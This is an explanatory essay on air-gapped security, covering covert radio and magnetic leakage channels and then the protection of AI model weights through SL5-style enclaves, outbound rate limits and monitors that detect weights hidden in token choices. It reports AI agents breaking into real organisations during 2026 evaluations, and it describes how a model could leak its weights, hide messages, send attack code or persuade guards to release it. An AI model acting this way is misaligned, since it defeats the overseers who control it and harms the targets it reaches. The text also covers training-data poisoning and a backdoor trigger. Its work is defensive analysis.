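A large AI model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about a terabyte. Stealing a file that size this way would take longer than a lifetime at most of the published rates. At the rate in the last row it would take ten months, but a receiver would have to stay within 3 metres of the machine, and the transmission would have to keep the memory busy throughout.

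Correcting errors adds little to the time needed to send a key. At 1,000 bits per second with 3% of bits wrong, a 256-bit key arrives with about eight mistakes, and even one mistake makes it useless. The program can send the key five times in 1.3 seconds. If Mallory then takes the majority value for each bit, she gets the whole key right about 94% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

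A slow leak can also add up. At 1 bit per second, a program that transmits all year sends 3.9 MB, or about 1,300 pages of text. If Alice switches the laptop on for only one hour a week, the program can send at most 3,600 bits a week. That is less than a sixth of a page, but enough for 14 keys.

A file's size protects it only if Mallory doesn't already have an encrypted copy. Suppose a company keeps a terabyte of encrypted backups on a connected server and the key on an isolated computer. If Mallory has copied the backups over the internet, she needs only the 256-bit key to read them. The company should keep the backups offline too, or split the key between two isolated computers, so that Mallory needs a hostile program and a receiver at both.

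### Sending commands in

About half the attack frameworks ESET studied couldn't receive commands once on the isolated machine. Staat and colleagues looked for a way to send commands by radio to a machine that has no radio. The metal tracks on a circuit board pick up some of the energy from strong radio signals nearby, and many small processors contain a converter that turns a voltage into a number. A program that reads this converter can detect when a transmitter switches on and off.

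All 14 circuit boards tested picked up the signal, including those of a drone and of several hardware wallets, which are small devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. One board received 1,000 bits per second from a 20-watt transmitter 20 metres away. About 6% of the bits were wrong, which standard error correction could repair. Reception also worked from 5 metres away through a concrete wall.

The attacker's program must already be running on the device and must know which settings make that device model sensitive. Staat and colleagues tested boards without their cases, and had to replace the locked processors in the wallets with unlocked ones. They think the method might extend to laptops but haven't shown it. They also haven't combined it with an outgoing signal, though they see no fundamental obstacle. If someone combines the two, Mallory could exchange messages with an isolated device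 without waiting for anyone to carry a drive.

### Outside the laboratory

Several groups have confirmed that the physical effects are real. BitJabber and EMLoRa transmitted data from a computer's memory, and neither came from Guri's group. They predate RAMBO and used different equipment, so they support the idea behind RAMBO but not its particular figures. Kuhn and Anderson, Guri's group and Sun's group have all made displays or their cables transmit. Sun's group has published its code and settings so that others can repeat the tests.

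ESET reviewed attack frameworks and found no confirmed use of these methods in real attacks. Such transmissions leave no trace on a drive or in a network log, but ESET did not rely only on those traces, because it had also examined the code of most of the frameworks.

Spies are known to have used hidden radio transmitters. From 1976 to 1984, Soviet devices inside 16 IBM typewriters at American diplomatic buildings in the Soviet Union recorded what the staff typed and sent it out in short radio bursts. In 2014 *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had reached computers with no internet connection through small transmitters hidden in USB plugs and circuit boards. A purpose-built transmitter is stronger and more reliable than a memory chip used as one, so an attacker who can tamper with the equipment before delivery has little reason to use the software methods in the table. Those methods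 are more useful to an attacker who can get a program into the machine but can't alter its hardware.

### Distance

TEMPEST rules divide equipment into "red", which handles unencrypted secrets, and "black", which doesn't, and keep the two apart. The distance needed depends on the method. *COVID-bit* (2022) recommends in its subtitle staying at least 2 metres from an isolated computer, whereas TEMPEST-LoRa worked at 132 metres. Few organisations control that much land, and walls can't fully replace distance. Sun and colleagues received messages 15 metres away through a concrete outer wall 30 cm thick.

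Distance is a much better defense against magnetic signals. In the simplest case, doubling the distance cuts the field strength to one-eighth and the signal power to one sixty-fourth.

These figures apply only if Mallory's receiver is outside. If it is a hacked phone or watch that an employee brings into the room, the fence around the building doesn't help. Banning personal devices from the room is cheap and protects against several of the methods in the table. Guri warns that such bans are hard to enforce, but a locked room with one door is easier to control than an office.

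### Metal

A well-made closed metal box blocks radio waves both entering and leaving. Guri found that copper foil stopped the RAMBO signal, and Staat and colleagues found that wrapping a device's plastic case in aluminium foil stopped the device from receiving signals. The usual TEMPEST tests measure only what equipment emits, so a device can pass them and still respond to signals from outside.

Shielding only the cable isn't enough, since all the video cables Sun and colleagues tested had metal shielding and still leaked a signal strong enough to receive. Gaps around doors and holes for cables weaken a shielded room, and any wire that passes through the wall can carry signals out. A filter on the power line removes fast changes in current, but slow ones are harder to remove, so Alice can run her laptop on its battery and recharge it only while it is off.

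Metal shielding is least effective against slowly changing magnetic fields. A radio wave at 1 GHz penetrates only about 0.002 mm into copper, so a sheet 1 mm thick blocks almost all of it, but a field that changes 50 times a second penetrates about 9 mm. Guri's group designed an attack called ODINI that uses slow magnetic signals to get data out of a computer inside a metal cage. Thick iron or special magnetic alloys protect better but are heavy and expensive, so it may be easier to keep everyone a few metres away.

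### Removing parts, jamming and monitoring

Removing the speakers and microphones prevents the easiest attacks that use sound, and covering the indicator lights with black tape in a windowless room prevents most of those that use light. The fans and power supply have to stay, but their sounds are much harder to control.

A radio jammer masks the signal with noise, but it also disrupts legitimate equipment, possibly including medical devices, and the hostile program can switch to another frequency. Another program can jam RAMBO from inside the computer by reading and writing memory at random. Guri notes that this slows the computer down and that malware with enough privileges can switch the jamming program off. Running the suspect program inside a virtual machine didn't stop RAMBO, which still transmitted with less than 1% of bits wrong, although heavy use of the host computer could interrupt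 it.

Guri found that programs monitoring memory use for suspicious patterns raised many false alarms, because hundreds of ordinary processes use memory all the time. A radio monitor outside the computer is harder for malware to tamper with, but TEMPEST-LoRa signals look much like those of any other LoRa device. Choi and colleagues suggest logging every time the computer switches a USB device on or off. This may be more practical, because USB devices such as mice rarely need to restart hundreds of times in an afternoon. They haven't tested such a detector, and malware with full control of the computer could falsify the log.

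### Whether air gaps are still worth having

Some people conclude from this research that air gaps no longer work. Others usually reply that these attacks are slow, work only at short range and require a machine that is already infected.

Covert channels require an earlier infection, but attackers have repeatedly infected isolated machines. Most of them got in on a USB drive and could send the stolen data out on the same drive, faster and in larger amounts, so they had no need for a radio signal from a memory chip. Covert channels become more valuable when Alice has blocked the ordinary ways to get data out. If she brings files in only on write-once discs, or through a data diode that points inward, a hostile program can still arrive in a file, and a covert channel may be its only way to send data out. The organisations with the strictest air gaps therefore have the most reason to worry about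 covert channels. They are also the most likely to have only a few such machines, which they can afford to put in a shielded room.

Short range is a real obstacle for the attacker. Mallory could attack a million connected computers from her desk, but to get data from a machine with no network, she needs a receiver near it or a hacked device that someone carries close to it. If TEMPEST-LoRa works as well in the field as in the tests, she might be able to use an existing LoRa receiver instead of placing her own, but only if one is within range.

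The slowness of these channels protects large files well but keys hardly at all. An ordinary internet connection of 1 gigabit per second can move a one-terabyte file in a little over two hours. At RAMBO's best rate, the same file would take 250 years, but a password would take a fraction of a second.

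## Isolating a machine that runs an AI system

Suppose Alice runs an AI company, and the machines in her locked room hold its best model. An air gap helps her keep Mallory from copying the model's weights or sabotaging its training. It also helps her keep the model's own actions inside the room.

A defence can work well against theft but badly against a misbehaving model. Slowing all outgoing traffic can stop a thief, who has to get an enormous file out of the building, but a model could do damage by sending a short command, which would get through even a very slow connection.

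### Why AI strains an air gap

Alice's isolated laptop could manage with one USB drive a week, but an AI company needs much more. The personal blog tianpan.co (2026) lists outside services that builders of ordinary AI systems take for granted, including models run by other companies, models that grade the system's answers, monitoring tools, and stores of model files and passwords. According to the blog, a system that loses its connection "does not degrade gracefully. It collapses." Alice would have to run her own copy of each service inside the air gap and carry in its updates.

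She also has to bring in training data. A terabyte of plain text is about 330 million pages. One person reading a page a minute without a break would need more than 600 years to check it, so software has to do most of the checking.

A large data centre may hold 100,000 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Their servers have firmware and management controllers that somebody has to update and repair. Researchers want to change their code many times a day, often from an office in another city.

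The model's answers have to leave the isolated machine to be useful. People act on those answers, and they may use machines outside the air gap to run code that the model wrote.

### Five levels of security

In 2024 the US research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which introduced five security levels for AI models. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises each level by the attackers it can probably stop.

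| Level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level hackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable state-level hackers |

Nobody can test an SL5 claim directly, because the operations that the defence has to stop are secret.

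No company can build SL5 defences quickly, because they involve special buildings and chips. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by one of the group's leaders, described it as having about 40 people from across the industry. By 2026, its technical side alone had about 100.

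*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Its acknowledgments include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, with a disclaimer that contributors don't necessarily endorse the draft.

This kind of isolation is mainly intended for a company whose models do much of its AI research. Such a company can earn more by using its best models internally than by selling access to them, so it can keep them on a network with no public servers. A company can't isolate a chatbot it sells to the public in this way.

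### A network with a second boundary inside it

Under the SL5 draft, Alice would build two boundaries. The outer one surrounds the whole SL5 network, which has no connection to any outside network. All its equipment is in rooms built to the standards for American intelligence facilities, with radio shielding and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

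The inner boundary surrounds the weight enclaves, the only places where machines may handle the weights directly. Only signed code that has passed tests may run there, so researchers can't log in and try things out. They query the model through a narrow interface. Code the model writes for experiments it designs runs on confined machines outside the enclave, where it can't reach the weights.

Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Staff carry copies of the model between buildings on encrypted drives. This is awkward for companies that train one model in several data centres at once, because the sites have to keep exchanging weight updates. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest exchanging drives once a day.

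The wider SL5 network may span several cities. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it. The draft calls this network air-gapped, which is strictly true only if no outsider's equipment carries the traffic. If Alice rents the line from a phone company, an intruder like Salt Typhoon can cut it, measure the traffic and attack the encryption devices. Thiergart and colleagues list the security of these long-distance links against attack by a state as an open question.

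The draft also calls for accelerators that decrypt data only inside the chip, so that someone who controls the rest of the server can't read the weights. Current products fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to help isolate their memory and check their code, and the makers don't claim to protect against physical attacks. New chip features take years to develop, so the draft recommends that companies start negotiating with chip makers early.

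Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, calls this kind of protection "the control that protects the control". He predicts that in two to five years AI will find security bugs before software is released, giving defenders a permanent advantage, but that attackers would gain the advantage if the weights of the bug-finding AI leaked. Attackers could also build such a model themselves, and CSIS says China soon will if it hasn't already, so protecting the weights may preserve the defenders' advantage for less time than Clinton hopes.

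Some of the remaining gaps concern people. Private companies can't investigate employees as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting is good enough for SL5. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and they ask how much assurance that certification provides.

### Limiting what can leave

The SL5 draft adds a safeguard that should work even if Mallory controls every computer in the enclave. Hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave. The least time she needs to copy the weights is their size divided by this limit. For a one-terabyte model:

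| Outbound limit | Time to copy the weights | Most data that can leave in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 10.8 TB |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 1.1 TB |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 10.8 GB |

At 1 megabit per second, Alice's researchers can get more than 3 million pages of text a day. A public chatbot that produces a terabyte of text a day needs about 100 times as much capacity, which is enough for Mallory to copy the weights in a day. The limit therefore gives much more protection to a model used by a few hundred employees than to one that serves millions of customers. Thiergart and colleagues haven't set a figure for the limit, because it depends on the model's size and the threats the company expects.

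Alice can lower the limit if she sends less, for example by summarising results inside the enclave or removing the reasoning that many models write before their final answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a service which sends each token separately adds about 200 bytes of packaging to it. A token is only about four characters of text, so the traffic is some 50 times larger than the answer. Sending complete answers would remove most of this overhead.

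Mallory can reduce the time she needs too. If ten enclaves hold copies of the model and she controls all of them, she can take a tenth of it from each, cutting 93 days to about nine. If she also stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model somewhat worse, she needs just over two days. But this would take all the outbound capacity, so answers would stop arriving and Alice would notice. If Mallory has one enclave and uses only 1% of its capacity to avoid attention, copying the model at 16 bits per weight takes 25 years.

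Anthropic has adopted upload limits of this kind, according to Rinberg. Ziyad Edher, who works on infrastructure and security there, discussed protecting its weights in *So you think you can airgap?* (Edher, 2026), a talk at the security conference BSidesSF. According to a third party's summary, he said a true air gap is impractical when researchers work remotely. The weights take up several terabytes, while legitimate traffic runs at megabytes per second, so a limit can slow a thief without getting in researchers' way. At 1 megabyte per second, copying 3 terabytes takes about five weeks. Anthropic also doesn't assume that its own computers are free of intruders.

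Edher and the SL5 draft agree on limiting outbound traffic but disagree about whether an outside connection should exist at all, partly because Edher describes a system that a company uses today, while the draft is a plan for 2028 or later. An outside connection still lets Mallory attack the machines from anywhere and keep trying, and a traffic limit designed to protect terabytes of data doesn't protect smaller secrets. A description of a new training method might fit on a few pages, and a rival could use it to build a similar model.

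### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

If Mallory controls the server that runs the model, she can send the weights out inside its answers. For each token in an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible choice, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "big" and "large" are about equally likely, Mallory can make the server pick "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, and the answer still reads normally.

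Rinberg and colleagues propose detecting hidden messages by repeating the AI system's work on a second server that Alice trusts. A computer's random choices come from a starting number called a seed. If Alice fixes the seed, the second server should choose exactly the same tokens when it gets the same question. Any difference may be a hidden message.

Unfortunately, honest servers also differ now and then, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. A tiny error can change the result when two tokens are nearly tied, and Mallory can hide her bits among these cases. With the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers' detector cut the share of the traffic that could carry stolen data to under 0.5%, while wrongly flagging less than 1% of honest output. They estimate that this would stretch the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200, for a service that sends out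 1,000 gigabytes a day. (They write "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the figures work only for gigabytes.)

Someone who steals a model's weights slowly may leave too little evidence in any single answer. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) built a monitor that adds up weak evidence over many answers, like a gambler who repeatedly bets that the server is dishonest.

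Suppose an honest server gives a suspicious answer, one with a difference that rounding doesn't easily explain, 10% of the time. The monitor starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 5.5 after each suspicious answer and halves it after each ordinary one. For an honest server the average multiplier is

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,

so the bet is fair and the monitor can't expect to win. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville shows that the chance of the score ever reaching 200 is then at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. If Mallory's tampering makes half the answers suspicious, the score typically passes 200 after about 11 answers.

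The real monitor averages seven such bets, each with its own threshold for what counts as suspicious. The chance of a false alarm, including the risk that the monitor was set up with the wrong rates, is at most 1% as long as the questions and software stay similar to those used in setup. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models. It always raised the alarm when the attacker didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never raised it for an honest server.

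An attacker who knew the seed did much better, because she could see which tokens were nearly tied and tamper only with those. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor missed her in every run of 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token.

At that rate, sending a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens. A service that produces 1,000 gigabytes of text a day would need nearly three years to write them, and the monitor would have many more than 250 answers to catch her in. But a 256-bit encryption key takes only about 8,400 tokens, which she could send in about 30 answers of roughly 280 tokens, the average length of the honest answers in the study. Alice should therefore keep valuable keys off the machines that answer questions, along with customers' private data where she can.

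Mallory could also hide data in the packets that carry the answers, for example in their timing or in numbers that the sender can choose freely. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that receives every packet, replaces those numbers, evens out the timing and forwards it. The gateway doesn't change the text, so Alice would also need to check the answers. Both studies of how to do that share a co-author, Keri Warr of Anthropic, so an independent test would make the results more convincing.

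### What comes in with the imports

An air gap doesn't protect Alice from Mallory's data if Alice carries it in herself. The SL5 draft keeps all outside data in a physically separate area while software screens it and people review what the software flags. The screening covers text, code, pictures, sound and video, because any of them could influence a model. Alice records which version of the software checked each file, so she can recheck the file when better detectors arrive. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best methods available are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries".

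Removing everything except plain text from incoming files protects ordinary computers well, but an AI model can be attacked through the text itself. Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026) describes how an attacker can email false instructions that an AI agent stores in its long-term memory and keeps using. A document on a disc could plant such instructions in an isolated agent's memory.

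Mallory can also poison the training data. According to Vedomosti, Katie Paxton-Fear and colleagues showed that fewer than ten malicious examples can lead a model to write insecure code, even for new tasks, while it still appears to work normally. Suppose Alice imports a million examples, ten of them are poisoned, and her reviewers read 10,000 at random. The chance that they see even one of the ten is

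1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%,

and they would still have to recognise it.

If Alice then uses the isolated model to write software for her other computers, that software carries the flaws out through the approved route. Mallory can exploit them on a connected machine without reaching the isolated one.

A backdoor can also stay inactive until someone uses a particular word. Researchers at Binghamton University put one into a language model that planned a robot's actions. 24tv.ua's *Инженеры смогли обмануть робота так, чтобы тот отрезал пальцы пользователя* reports that when they added the letters "CF" to a request to fetch and slice an apple, the model changed the last step to cutting a hand. The knife and hand were plastic. The researchers controlled both the model and the trigger, so the demonstration doesn't show how easily an outsider could do this. But the trigger was part of a spoken request, so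 disconnecting the robot from the network wouldn't have prevented the attack.

The Binghamton team built a second system, also based on a language model, that checks each step of the plan against the earlier steps. Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, describes it as fairly accurate. Alice should build such a checker from a different model, since two copies of the same imported model may share a backdoor.

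Comparing independent builds can expose an infected compiler, but it works less well for AI models. Anyone who retrains the model on the same poisoned data may get the same backdoor, and nobody can read a trillion weights the way a programmer reads source code. Alice can reduce the risk by training her own model instead of importing one, but she still needs data from outside.

### Altering the model while it runs

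Mallory may not need to poison the training if she can change the weights in the server's memory. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium showed that this was possible on an Nvidia computing platform, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. In one test, the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, it told someone with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and users had no sign that anything had changed.

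Nobody had tampered with the chips before delivery. The attacker needs access to a part that helps run the data centre, either a server's management controller or a data processing unit, which is a small computer that handles tasks such as networking. Some security settings must also be off. Nvidia called the scenarios hypothetical and already known to the industry, and said strong memory protection can block them. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but stresses that they depend on how operators configure them.

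An air gap would keep Mallory from reaching these parts over the internet, but a program brought in on a drive, or an employee, could still reach them over the data centre's internal network. Management controllers also have many flaws. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 in firmware used in data centres, and working attacks for nine of them. An isolated site tends to install fixes late, so it has more reason to keep the controllers on a separate network.

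Rinberg and colleagues propose replaying answers on a second server to catch thieves. This could also reveal altered weights, because the altered model would choose different tokens from the clean one, unless Mallory had changed the second server in the same way.

### A terminal that only receives

Organisations that want to use an AI model without training it have much simpler needs. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) proposes a terminal for places such as hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies. The terminal runs the model itself and has no ordinary network connection. It gets updates and data by satellite or digital television broadcast, through a receiver that contains no transmitter. Encryption keys enter and results leave as light signals between screens and cameras at close range.

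The paper lists every way into the terminal and classifies each by what an attacker needs: a network connection, a line of sight or physical contact. It counts the broadcast receiver as needing a radio transmitter nearby. Since nothing on the list can be reached through a network, the paper concludes that a remote attacker has no way in. This rules out remote logins and means a worm spreading through the hospital's computers can't reach the terminal.

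The proof depends heavily on how Srinivasan and Vasu define a remote attack. The terminal accepts any data with a valid signature. If Mallory breaks into the broadcaster over the internet and gains control of its signing key, she can send a hostile update to every terminal within range of the satellite, possibly thousands of them. Srinivasan and Vasu classify this as a supply-chain threat, not a remote attack, although they allow their remote attacker to control suppliers' computers. The result for a hospital is the same under either classification. The hostile update that SolarWinds' customers received also had a valid signature.

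Patients' records couldn't leave by the receive-only link, just as data can't leave through a data diode that points inward. But a hostile update could alter the model's advice, and the terminal would have no connection for reporting the problem.

One of the three versions they describe uses an ordinary internet connection with outgoing traffic switched off in software. This is logical isolation, which they acknowledge works only if the software and its settings are correct. They also assume clean hardware and guarded premises, and say they don't prove the software free of flaws. They have filed a provisional patent application covering parts of the design, and Srinivasan works for a company called 6Hats AI Labs, so they have an interest in the design's success, though readers can check the argument without relying on them.

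### When the model is the adversary

The SL5 draft treats a misbehaving model as a kind of insider. Many defences against spies also work against such a model, including shielded rooms, the limit on outbound traffic and the rule that two people must approve important operations. But the first version contains no measures designed specifically for this threat and leaves them to later versions.

Such measures are needed because some defences against theft don't work against other threats. At 1 megabit per second, sending a terabyte takes 93 days, but sending a 100-kilobyte program takes less than a second. A limit on the data rate that stops the model from copying itself out would not stop it from sending out a program that attacks another computer.

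Replaying answers also can't detect a message that the model itself hides in its answer, because the trusted server runs the same model and produces the same message. It only detects a server that departs from what the model would have written. Rinberg and colleagues state that their method doesn't protect against a model that reveals its own weights this way. The model would first have to read its weights, which is a good reason to run its experiments on machines that can't access them.

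The two aims can also conflict. If Alice removes the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, she saves capacity and gives rivals less to copy, but she also takes away text that her staff could examine for signs of misbehaviour. She can resolve this by keeping the reasoning and the people or programs that check it inside the enclave, though more people then need access to the most sensitive room.

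An air gap helps most when an outsider has tricked an AI agent. The researchers in Vedomosti's report warn about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted material and the ability to send data out. A single malicious message can be enough to make such an agent leak confidential information. An air gap stops the agent from sending the data directly to Mallory, but the data could still leave through a physical covert channel, or in an answer that an employee takes outside, perhaps because the model persuaded them to.

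Alice also has to decide what to do with the model's output. If staff only read the answers, any harm depends on how they use them. If they run the model's code on a connected computer, the model can act outside the isolated machine through that code. They can test the code on an isolated machine first, but a program can run harmlessly in the test and do something different later. For dangerous capabilities, Alice could allow only answers in a fixed form, such as a number or a choice from a list. This would leave the model much less room to hide anything in its output, but would also make it much less useful.

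### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation, according to OpenAI's incident report. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. All of these models reached their victims over a network, so their machines must have had some connection to the outside. Any isolation was therefore logical, and none of the models crossed a physical air gap.

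On 13 October 2026 a group of scientists published a letter asking for air gaps by default. The AI researcher Yann LeCun regards the incidents as engineering failures. He has a good case, since the tests at Anthropic were misconfigured, which is enough to explain how a program got out without a theory of rogue AI. But the risk of such failures also supports the scientists' request. When software enforces the isolation, one wrong setting can connect a model to the internet, whereas a machine with no cable or wireless hardware stays offline until somebody installs a connection.

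Air gaps can also be badly engineered, and some supposedly isolated networks have turned out to have a connection. A company that adopted air gaps by default would still have to inspect them and record everything that crossed them.

Both companies had reacted before the letter appeared. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a broad pause on tool use by its most capable models, including in training. Pausing prevents new escapes while it lasts, but the companies need a safer set-up before they resume. Nvidia announced a security platform that month designed to guard against hardware attacks and keep AI agents from going rogue, Scripps News reports. It gives operators more ways to monitor agents, which helps them notice an escape but doesn't physically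 prevent one.

An air gap is more practical for some uses of a model than for others. Hacking tests are the easiest to isolate, because a company can copy the target systems into the isolated room and lose only some realism. Training is harder, since agents often learn by using live websites and outside tools, which the company would have to imitate or copy into the room. A public chatbot can't be air-gapped at all, so a policy of air-gapping by default would need an exception for it. The company could still require every model to pass its most dangerous tests in isolation before anyone connects it to customers.

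## Communicating without trusting the network, even against a superhuman adversary

Until now Mallory has had human abilities, sometimes with AI tools. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater replace her with AIvan, an artificial superintelligence that tries to intercept a message from Alice to Bob. AIvan's abilities grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and Alice and Bob keep adding defences.

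### Four defences against AIvan

The middle column of the table gives the scenario's four defences in order. The other two columns follow from how each defence works.

| If AIvan can | Alice and Bob add | They still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Break into connected computers and find stored keys | Keys kept offline | Offline machines that are clean and don't leak |
| Pick up signals from an offline machine | Metal shielding | A cipher that AIvan can't break |
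| Break today's public-key methods with a quantum computer | Post-quantum algorithms | AIvan having no fast way to solve the new problems either |
| Solve any mathematical problem | A one-time pad made from true randomness | A pad that is random, used once and known only to them |

If Alice encrypts a message with a pad, she doesn't need post-quantum encryption for it. But she has to store the pad, so she needs the offline machine and the shielding even more.

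A whole pad is harder to leak than a key because it is much larger. Over a covert channel of 1,000 bits per second, Alice's ten-year supply of 365 MB would take 34 days to leak, while a key would take less than a second. But AIvan needs only the part of the pad that Alice will use next, which could leak in less than a minute.

New physics could affect how Alice makes and keeps the pad, but not Shannon's proof that the pad is secure, because the proof doesn't depend on physics. If AIvan learned to predict the electronic noise that her random number generator measures, it could work out the pad without stealing it. Alice can protect herself by also rolling dice and adding the two sets of random digits together, since the sum is random as long as either set is. She has no similar remedy if AIvan finds a kind of signal that passes through metal.

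AIvan may also guess the message without decrypting it, which perfect secrecy doesn't prevent. If AIvan is 90% sure from the news and Alice's habits that she will tell Bob to evacuate, it will still be 90% sure after intercepting her message. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could infer so much from little evidence that withholding information is an unreliable check on it. Cover traffic at least keeps the timing and length of Alice's messages from giving AIvan new evidence.

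The scenario is only about interception. None of the four defences stops AIvan from cutting the cable.

### What intelligence can't change

The RAND researchers claim that computation, information theory and physics limit any adversary, however intelligent. This claim is strongest where the evidence AIvan needs doesn't exist. Greater intelligence can help an adversary find evidence that others miss, but text encrypted with the pad doesn't contain enough information to recover the message, so without the pad a superintelligence learns no more from it than a child would.

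Physics also limits how many keys AIvan can try. Erasing one bit takes at least about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules at the temperature of deep space. An ordinary computer that counted through all 2²⁵⁶ values of a 256-bit key would therefore need at least 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules, about the lifetime output of 25 billion suns. A computer that erased nothing could in theory avoid this limit. A quantum computer would need only about 2¹²⁸ steps to find the key, but at a billion steps per second, one quantum computer would still take 10²² years.

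But this limit applies only to trying keys one by one. AIvan would look for a shortcut, and nobody has proved that any practical public-key method lacks one. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that computational complexity theory puts no practical bound on what an AI can do, because its results concern methods that solve every case of a problem, and a particular case may have some regularity that makes it easy. Cryptographers choose keys at random to avoid such easy cases, but they can't prove that the remaining cases are hard. The limits from information theory are therefore much firmer than those from computation, so a message that must stay secret from AIvan should be encrypted with a one-time pad.

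Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that an AI could break mathematical limits. He thinks it would more likely find an unexpected way to make the assumptions behind a limit false. The Soviet Union's duplicate pad pages, for example, violated an assumption of Shannon's proof, though the proof itself was sound.

To get past a defence quickly, an AI has to find a flaw, obtain the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responds. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* argues that intelligence alone isn't enough for any of these steps, because each depends on how the particular system is built. The system's engineers can therefore make each step harder.

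Vermeer and Heitzenrater aim to make AIvan spend more time, computing power and energy, and to raise the chance that someone notices it, but they don't promise perfect protection. Detection becomes more likely only when AIvan has to do something noticeable. Copying encrypted traffic from a cable leaves no trace that Alice could find, but tampering with her laptop or approaching one of her colleagues might.

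### Defences that people have already beaten

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the RAND report is clearly wrong to suggest that "many existing safeguards against people accessing information might be sufficient" against an arbitrarily intelligent AI, because ordinary people have already defeated the safeguards RAND recommends. Stuxnet, for example, crossed an air gap. A person can also carry a secret out of a shielded room or reveal a key, and bandwidth limits don't help if the attacker needs to send only a little data.

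The post is right about safeguards as organisations usually run them, but its examples don't show AIvan breaking a physical or mathematical limit. Stuxnet needed someone to carry it across the air gap. A better policy on removable drives might have stopped it, while no policy could have made an unpatched computer on the internet as safe. But Alice's air gap would still depend on the people who carry things across it, so a superhuman attacker would probably succeed at least as often as human attackers have.

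The commentary's second objection is that there may not be enough time. RAND wants experts to keep re-evaluating each safeguard, which could take years. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months, defenders will have to finish the work before they know exactly what they face.

Making a whole country safe would also be an enormous job. Alice and Bob protect one message and will put up with a lot of inconvenience to do it. A hostile AI could attack whichever target had the weakest protection, whether water systems, food supplies, weapons, power stations or millions of self-driving cars. It might also invent a weapon that nobody had prepared for. The AIvan scenario therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a few people can keep some messages secret, but it provides little evidence about whether a whole country can be made safe.

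According to the commentary, it is still worth trying to defend the target, because defences around it work regardless of who built the AI or why it attacks. They would therefore also help against a criminal using a freely downloadable model, whereas training one company's model to behave well wouldn't.

### Five guards and one argument

AIvan may find it easier to persuade someone to hand over the pad than to steal it. In the early 2000s the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers, who played the guard and had to refuse to let him out. According to the commentary, he often won, though not always. He didn't publish the conversations, and a few games between people are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. But they show that firmly resolving in advance to refuse isn't enough.

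The RAND report answers that because persuasion is uncertain, an organisation can protect itself by requiring several people to act together. It concludes that AIvan's chance of success "can be reliably made into a vanishingly small chance". Whether that is true depends on how the guards fail.

Suppose five guards each hold one share of the pad, and reading a message requires all five. If AIvan has a 10% chance of persuading each guard, and their decisions are independent, it gets all five shares with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

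Now suppose there is a 1% chance that AIvan has an argument that works on everyone. To keep the risk from each guard at 10%, let its chance of persuading a guard without that argument be about 9.1%. With *k* guards, it succeeds with probability

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091ᵏ.

| Guards who must agree | Independent decisions | 1% chance of an argument that works on all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
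| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1% |

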